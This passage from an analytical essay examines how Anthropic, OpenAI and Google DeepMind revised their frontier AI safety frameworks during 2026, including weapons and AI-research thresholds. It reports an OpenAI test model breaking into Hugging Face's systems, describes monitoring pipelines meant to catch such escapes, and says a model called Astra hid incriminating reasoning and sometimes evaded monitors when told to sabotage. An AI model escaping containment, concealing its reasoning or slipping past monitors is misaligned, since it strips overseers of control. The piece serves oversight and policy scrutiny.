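### The biological threshold in version 3.3

Anthropic's records of version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, are also nearly identical to each other, but they are much less useful. The main item is that Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the account of how the harm would come about. Readers can tell from this that Anthropic thinks the new threshold is better, but not what it is or what was wrong with the old one.

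The table compares the wording in version 3.1 with that in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic reported no other change to this threshold, so the new wording presumably dates from version 3.3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps attackers | Takes the place of scarce human experts |
| Who the attackers are | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
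| What they achieve | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from designing the agent to spreading it, which would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| How bad the weapon is | Potentially far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What counts as "otherwise" | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

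The rule became looser in one respect and stricter in another. A model that saves a weapons team months of work by correcting its laboratory methods, but leaves the team needing a famous virologist for the hardest step, could have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one. A model that fully replaces the virologist, but only for a disease about as deadly as COVID-19, crosses the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater damage.

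The loosening probably matters more in practice. A model is likely to become a great help to experts before it can replace them, so Anthropic can now wait longer before extending its weapons safeguards to these uses. There is a decent argument for the new wording, though Anthropic didn't make it in either record. "Significantly help" is so broad that a company may struggle to show that a strong model falls short of it, and Anthropic had complained in February about thresholds too blurry to settle. A test of whether a model can do a particular expert's job is easier to imagine.

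Mowshowitz thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic would now consider only that scenario. A model might make an attack more likely in another way, such as by letting many moderately skilled people divide up the work.

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its 2023 baseline for help with weapons without saying so. It has now restored a similar baseline for novel weapons in a new footnote, again without saying so. The threshold for helping novices still has no baseline.

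### Reports between the reports

The second change listed in the notes on version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", the separate analyses Anthropic must produce when a much stronger model arrives between Risk Reports.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to provide this analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. It now has to do so only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. For example, Anthropic might release a very strong model and discuss its risks in the system card, then release a slightly stronger one a month later. The old rule required a discussion of both models, while the new rule requires one only for the first. This avoids some repetition, and the earlier analysis would usually apply to the later model, but the change still loosens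 the requirement, which the word "refines" doesn't convey.

Anthropic made a more important change to the rules for internal models, meaning those it uses but hasn't released. In version 3.1, it had to report on an internal model that added significant risk under any of the policy's four thresholds, including the two for chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, only risks from misaligned models and from automated research counted. Anthropic made this change silently in 3.2, 3.3 or 3.4. It isn't in the updates page or the changelog for any of them, although the redlines should show it.

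Anthropic may have reasoned that an internal model can't help a terrorist who has no access to it. That is mostly right, but it ignores theft and dishonest employees. The gap is limited, because once a model falls within the scope of a Risk Report for some other reason, Anthropic has to assess it against every threat, including weapons. That leaves out only models that are unusually good at biology and unremarkable otherwise, such as specialised research tools. Readers concerned about biological risk would want to know this, and Anthropic could have told them in one sentence of the changelog.

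The remaining item, "minor terminology changes", seems accurate. Anthropic renamed its sabotage threshold, which now refers to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but kept the definition.

Three weeks before version 3.3, Anthropic wrote a much better change note for a less binding document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 5 May it recorded that it had moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It explained that it had put the people and money into another security goal, which it expected to bring larger safety benefits, and that early discussions had left it doubtful that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The entry shows the old date, the new date, the reason and that the company is running late, and the same format would have suited the biological threshold.

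### Version 3.4 and its reasons

For version 3.4, effective on 8 July, Anthropic listed the same five changes in both records. The reasons are mostly in the changelog.

| Change | On the updates page | In the changelog | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | To "better track the threat model of concern" | It shouldn't count as crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser |
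| Who reads the unredacted Risk Report | The old and new rules, with no reason | Some information is too sensitive for the whole staff, especially as the company grows | Looser |
| Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | To avoid rushed analysis | The same, with more detail | Looser |
| Anthropic must show where it has removed material | No reason | Its previous report already did this | Stricter |
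| Several outside reviewers may each see part of a report | "Clarifies" | "Clarifies" | Looser |

Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic shared the full Risk Report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now has to share the full report with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. This is still more than *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) promised most staff, which was only summaries of the reports in use then.

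Anthropic explained in the changelog that some information may be "both material to our risk assessment and highly sensitive". Most employees may therefore not see facts that affect the company's conclusions about how dangerous its models are. This is awkward because the policy relies on employees as a check. It states that many of them read the full text and can object if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers may be enough, depending on who they are, but the policy doesn't specify who chooses them. The number is also fixed, so the share of staff who must see the report will shrink as the company grows.

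A good argument for having fewer readers is that each one is another way for secrets to leak, and a Risk Report could include weaknesses in Anthropic's own security. A company with thousands of employees can't easily keep something confidential among all of them, though the old rule probably suited Anthropic when it was smaller.

The new rule on redactions is stricter than either record suggests. According to the changelog, Anthropic must disclose "at a high level" when it removes something. The policy itself requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly.

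The fifth change is the hardest to accept as one that only "clarifies" the policy. Version 3.1 described sharing "the Risk Report" with one or more reviewers, which most naturally means that each of them got all of it. Anthropic may now divide the report among specialists, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. A biologist can judge the biology chapter better than a security expert can. But outside reviewers are supposed to comment on the overall level of risk, and a reviewer who has read only one chapter can't do that. If Anthropic splits a report, there may be nobody outside the company who has read all of it.

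### The AI research threshold in numbers

Anthropic has defined dramatic acceleration of AI research in four ways since 2025. The table leaves out the replacement test, which Anthropic added in version 3.1 and didn't change afterwards.

| Edition | What has to double | Compared with | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Growth in the effective compute behind the world's most capable model | The average from 2018 to 2024 | 35x a year becomes about 1,000x |
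| 3.0 | "AI progress" | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | None |
| 3.1 | Progress in AI systems' overall abilities, plausibly because of AI | The progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help | As an example, 9x a year becomes 81x |
| 3.4 | The same | That expected progress and also the fastest sustained progress before AI helped significantly | The same example |

In version 2.1, Anthropic kept the thousandfold figure from October 2024, which is 35 squared, rounded down. The detailed definition covered the best model from any developer and didn't require AI to be the cause. Read literally, it meant that a rival could have triggered Anthropic's threshold by spending enough on chips.

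In February, Anthropic kept the idea of two years of progress in one year but dropped effective compute and the 1,000x figure. Readers who remembered version 2.1 would have assumed that 1,000x still applied, while new readers might have thought that a model crossed the threshold if it doubled every researcher's output, which is a much lower bar. The changelog entry for 3.0 doesn't discuss the threshold.

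The example in version 3.1 shows how much lower. If computing power grows 3x a year and better algorithms add another 3x, the total is 9x a year, and doubling the rate of progress means 9 × 9 = 81x in a year. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double its pace, as Stein-Perlman had pointed out about the 2024 threshold. Here algorithms have to improve 27x, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. A model that only doubled the pace of research on algorithms would produce 9x from algorithms and 27x in total, well short of the threshold.

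Anthropic stated plainly on its updates page that it meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity, but it didn't point out that this was the harder of the two readings.

The 1,000x and 81x figures are not directly comparable, because the older one included a 3x allowance for improvements made after training and the new example leaves it out. Without that allowance, the 2025 estimate was about 12x a year, and doubling that pace gives roughly 140x. The 9x is only an example, since Anthropic no longer names a baseline figure. The main change in version 3.1 was to the baseline, which went from a fixed past period to an estimate of how fast AI would be advancing if AI weren't helping. Neither record of that edition mentions this change.

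That new baseline caused the problem that Anthropic fixed in July. The next table extends Anthropic's example to three situations, using illustrative figures. In all three, the fastest sustained growth before AI helped was 9x a year.

| Situation | Expected growth without AI's help | Growth needed under 3.1 | Growth needed under 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 9x | 81x | 81x |
| Computing power stops growing | 3x | 9x | 81x |
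| Chips get cheaper and growth speeds up | 12x | 144x | 144x |

In the middle row, computing power has stopped growing. Human researchers alone would improve algorithms 3x a year, but with AI's help they manage 9x. Overall progress is therefore the same 9x as before the slowdown, but on a logarithmic scale it is double what people would have achieved alone. Under version 3.1, this would have counted as dramatic acceleration, provided that the trend "could" lead to more. Under version 3.4, progress also has to be double the old record, which means 81x.

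Anthropic described this situation in the changelog and said it "would not" consider the threshold crossed. It reasoned that if other factors keep slowing as fast as AI speeds things up, the trend may continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and Anthropic admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

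This is one of the best explanations in any of the company's changelogs, because it shows how the rule applies to a specific case. But it leaves out the other change to the wording. Version 3.1 required a trend that "could lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.4 requires one that "seems likely to". The explanation also doesn't mention that this part of the threshold can only be harder to cross in version 3.4, since any growth that passes the new test would have passed the old one, but not the reverse.

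The weakness in the argument for the change is the middle row, where AI systems produce half of all progress in algorithms. Systems that might have hidden flaws would be doing a large share of the work, and a thief would gain a great deal by stealing them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models covers some of this. But if the supply of chips recovered, growth would jump to 27x almost at once, and the company would have had no warning from the reworded threshold that AI was already doing so much of the research. The July wording is better if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but the April wording was better if it is meant to detect how much AI research AI is doing.

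### The August Risk Report

On 14 August, five weeks after version 3.4, Anthropic published a Risk Report describing its position on 15 July. That 30-day delay is the longest the new rule allows. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year before, but was now quite a while.

The report has a section on changes to the RSP and, at 186 pages, is far longer than any changelog. Mowshowitz found it more revealing than he had expected. He noticed that the threshold definitions had gone from simple statements to detailed ones, and he found the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He also thought it odd that the main threats still didn't include cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough by themselves. Williams and Freund had guessed that this was why Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the policy in February.

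According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, and concluded that it had not crossed the July threshold. On that estimate, it probably wouldn't have crossed the April threshold either, since that version also required AI to double the pace that people would manage alone. So the July change doesn't seem to have kept any model that existed at the time below the threshold.

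The margin was hard to measure, though. The report covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. Without tests that register improvements, Anthropic had to rely more on the exact wording of the threshold, which it had just changed twice in four months.

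Mowshowitz responded that he now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He would expect a company to rewrite a threshold or get round it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act anyway if a model was obviously dangerous but stayed below it. He accepted that developers must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he wanted a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to trigger that rule, and he wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

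### Google DeepMind's first list of changes

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the FSF on 17 April, two weeks after Anthropic published version 3.1 of its own framework. Google DeepMind listed the changes in six items, an improvement on its two earlier revisions, which were larger but came with no list of changes.

The main additions were a Security Level 2+ and Tracked Capability Levels, a further kind of threshold alongside the Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind also restructured its section on misalignment, which had been only "illustrative" in version 3.0. A reader has to compare the two editions to find out whether the rules in that section also became stricter.

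The list also doesn't cover the earlier editions, so Google DeepMind has never recorded in a change list that it dropped its testing schedule or reworded its first threshold for AI research. Anthropic's changelog has large gaps too, but it keeps its old entries, so version 3.4 still includes the March 2025 explanation of a dropped commitment.

The EU's Code of Practice may have prompted the list, but it didn't require Google to publish it, so Google deserves credit for doing so.

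## August to December 2026: OpenAI's rewrite and changes announced outside the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, from July 2026, is the newest known edition of any of the three frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed how they handle their strongest models, but they announced the changes in blog posts, in reports accompanying new models and, at Anthropic, in an essay by the chief executive.

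### What OpenAI changed in August

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of its ability to attack software. OpenAI then wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls.

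On 18 August, OpenAI described broader changes. It had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. New rules applied to the work that resumed.

| Subject | Earlier practice, as OpenAI described it | Practice from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning | All reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; any use of Astra with tools |
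| Code that a model writes | Not described | Runs only in more strongly isolated environments |
| Internet access | Not described | A single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks |
| Alignment | Research and tests already under way | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training |

The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A model could therefore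 keep running for up to an hour after the first suspicious activity.

OpenAI estimated the computing needed at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. Constantin (2026) called this a fifth of the machine in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That overstates the share, because the figure excludes computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

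None of this changed the published framework. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but gave no new wording or date. Axios used a stronger word, reporting the same day that OpenAI was "rewriting" the document. No third edition had appeared by 5 December 2026. Version 2 was then almost twenty months old, and Anthropic had published six editions of its own framework in that time.

There are therefore no version notes to assess, but the August post answers several of the five questions better than OpenAI's 2025 changelog did. OpenAI described the old and new scope of its monitoring, made clear that the rules had become stricter, and named the two events that had added urgency. Outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete, since they have never seen the old internal rules.

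The post is weakest on what went wrong. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring had not covered every run with tools, but did not write that the model that escaped was among those unmonitored. That detail came from the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who explained, in Constantin's account, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to Axios, OpenAI also stressed to reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true of the programme as a whole, but by its own account OpenAI imposed the first restrictions immediately after the breach.

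### What version 2 had not covered

The breach exposed a gap in the rules. Version 2 requires safeguards before wide internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and throughout development once a model reaches Critical. Neither rule seems to have covered a model below Critical that was only taking a test. OpenAI later wrote that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But no written rule required it to use those safeguards in research. The August practices fill that gap, and OpenAI could have made the change official by adding a sentence or two to the framework.

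OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, so Axios and Constantin were wrong to report that most of it dates from 2023. In that rewrite, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold, which Astra later reached, from working attacks "across all software projects" to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI did not list this change.

The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September fits the newer wording much better. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let the model run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that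 test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws.

One browser and one operating system is a small sample for "many" systems, and OpenAI deserves credit for not arguing that it was too small. The sample falls far short of "all software projects". A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack when given a general goal, so Astra might have qualified anyway. But the silent change of 2025, one of the few that made a rule stricter, made Astra's rating easier to justify.

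### A Critical model under the old edition

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later, under version 2.

Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August, OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue where it met the new controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it published the safeguards a Critical model needs, covering both malicious users and the model acting without permission. OpenAI can fairly say it put its requirements in place before it confirmed the rating. On a stricter reading, the halt would apply from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule Critical out. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked that way, but it isn't clear that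 OpenAI's does.

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the framework's phrase. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that there are further layers of protection on top of the model. Nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% at that layer is enough, because version 2 contains no figure to compare it with. AI Lab Watch had complained about the phrase "sufficiently minimize" sixteen months earlier.

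There is a reasonable case for acting first and updating the document later. A proper rewrite of a framework takes months, and OpenAI needed new controls within days. Methods also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to sabotage a task, it sometimes got past the internal monitors. An August edition that made chain-of-thought monitoring the required safeguard would have looked dated by September.

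That argument applies to the methods but not the rules. OpenAI could have added a rule that its strongest models must be monitored during tests, and described the techniques in its posts. Without that rule, it can narrow the new practice later and have no change to record in a changelog. California's SB 53 might not help either, since OpenAI designates a different document for that law.

### System cards with better change logs

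OpenAI keeps a more careful record of its system cards than of its framework. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a change log of six entries dated between 9 and 29 September. The framework's only change log is in an appendix.

Some of the six entries only announce new appendices, while others correct the substance. According to one, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier run incorrectly. According to another, the company removed a chart to reduce confusion. The first entry begins with "We clarify", but here the clarification goes against the company's interest by adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

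The log's entry on HealthBench omits the old scores, and the stated reason for deleting a chart, "to reduce confusion", is vague. But a reader who returns to the card after a month can see from the log what to reread.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a change log. It shows that OpenAI was still using the structure of version 2, with the same three tracked categories and High and Critical levels. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both AI self-improvement and biology and chemistry, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below High for self-improvement.

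That rating makes another part of the unfinished rewrite more urgent. The next level for self-improvement is Critical, and Mowshowitz had already objected that one of its two tests would come far too late to be useful. If OpenAI wants a better warning sign, it would do well to write one before its models get closer to Critical.

### Outside assessors and an inside team

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols for this work cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

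The programme looks stronger than either the outside audits that OpenAI promised in the 2023 Beta or the optional outside testing that replaced them in version 2. It is also described as a first phase, and because the framework doesn't require it, OpenAI could let it lapse without publishing a new edition of the framework. Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an article on safeguards from research through internal use to public release, the same span it had said in August that the framework would cover.

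The staff behind the framework may have changed as well. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework doesn't show which account is right, because Version 2 puts the Safety Advisory Group in charge, and OpenAI could reorganise the people who run the tests without changing that sentence.

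*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company that calls for agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. All developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. The proposal doesn't specify the exact limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.

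### Anthropic's archive of old goals

Anthropic records changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap in a list of updates and an archive of former goals, a different format from the one it uses for the RSP.

| | RSP changelog | Roadmap updates and archive |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | Rarely quoted; a reader needs the redline or the old edition | Kept in the archive |
| Dates | When the edition takes effect | When Anthropic set the goal, its deadline, and when Anthropic removed it |
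| Reason for a change | Ranges from a worked case to "better track the threat model" | Given in full for the deadline that moved in May 2026 |
| Result | Not recorded | Whether Anthropic met the goal |
| Binding on Anthropic | Yes | No |

Anthropic's goals are easier to archive than the rules in its RSP. A goal is usually one sentence with a deadline, which Anthropic either meets or doesn't, while a rule may depend on a definition several pages away. But the RSP has only four capability thresholds, so a page with every former wording of each would be short. With such a page, readers could have quickly seen that the test for AI research changed in February, April and July.

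The Roadmap format doesn't make Anthropic's judgement of its own success any easier to check. In April, Anthropic recorded that it had finished a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Because the report is internal, outsiders know little about it except that it exists.

The RSP updates page and the Roadmap's own list have also diverged. Anthropic announced the completed goals of 2 April in both, but the updates page did not mention the security deadline it moved on 5 May or the jailbreak goal it completed on 6 October. On 13 November, when Anthropic was showing version 3.4 as current, the page still had no entry later than 14 August. Leaving out the two Roadmap changes broke no rule, because Anthropic had promised to log only changes to the policy there, but readers who took the April entry as a precedent would have missed them.

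### Commitments in an essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined possible legislation for frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Earlier in the autumn, Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The table compares these steps with the nearest rule in the RSP.

| Step | Nearest rule in the RSP | What outsiders can see |
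|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Pretraining of the next model put off by at least six weeks, to January | A statement that Anthropic is free to pause when it sees fit | Only what Anthropic reports |
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Risk Reports must justify the risk that remains | Releases |
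| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Risk Reports cover models that do large-scale autonomous research, with no waiting period | Only what Anthropic reports |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay is the clearest use so far of the sentence about pausing that Anthropic added in version 3.1. Amodei said the delay was for security and alignment work and that no incident had prompted it. The 14-day wait, which he called an experiment, addresses the same danger as the AI research threshold. Anthropic had concluded in August that it hadn't crossed that threshold, so the policy wouldn't have required a wait.

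None of these steps appears to have entered the RSP. In mid-November the updates page had no entry for the embedded evaluators, although Anthropic had already committed to them. Amodei described all of the actions as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time", so they were not yet formal on 30 November.

The essay also contains a larger promise, in a parenthesis. Amodei argues that pausing AI development would be both infeasible and undesirable, and that AI can be built safely, then adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the two promises to delay in the RSP, this one doesn't depend on what competitors do. The essay doesn't specify whether he meant it as a commitment, as a policy would have to. If he did, it is stronger than anything in the current policy, but it deserves much less weight if he was only describing his attitude.

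Anthropic has some good reasons to keep such steps out of the RSP for now. Every revision needs the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a lot of procedure for trying out a 14-day wait. If a company had to write each experiment into its policy, it would probably run fewer. The drawback is that Anthropic won't have to announce when an experiment ends. If it drops the 14-day wait next spring, no redline will show the change. The Roadmap would suit these steps well, since its goals are voluntary and dated, and there is a record when Anthropic drops one.

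### The three frameworks in December 2026

| Framework | Newest known edition | Last confirmed as newest | Practices announced elsewhere since |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Embedded evaluators, delayed pretraining, paused general releases, 14-day wait |
| Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | 5 December 2026 | Monitoring and isolation during training, embedded assessors |
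| FSF | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | None known |

Google DeepMind's latest version is the least certain of the three. Its safety page listed version 3.1 as the newest on 29 July, and another could have appeared in the four months since. The company promises to review its framework at least once a year, so the next review isn't due until April 2027.
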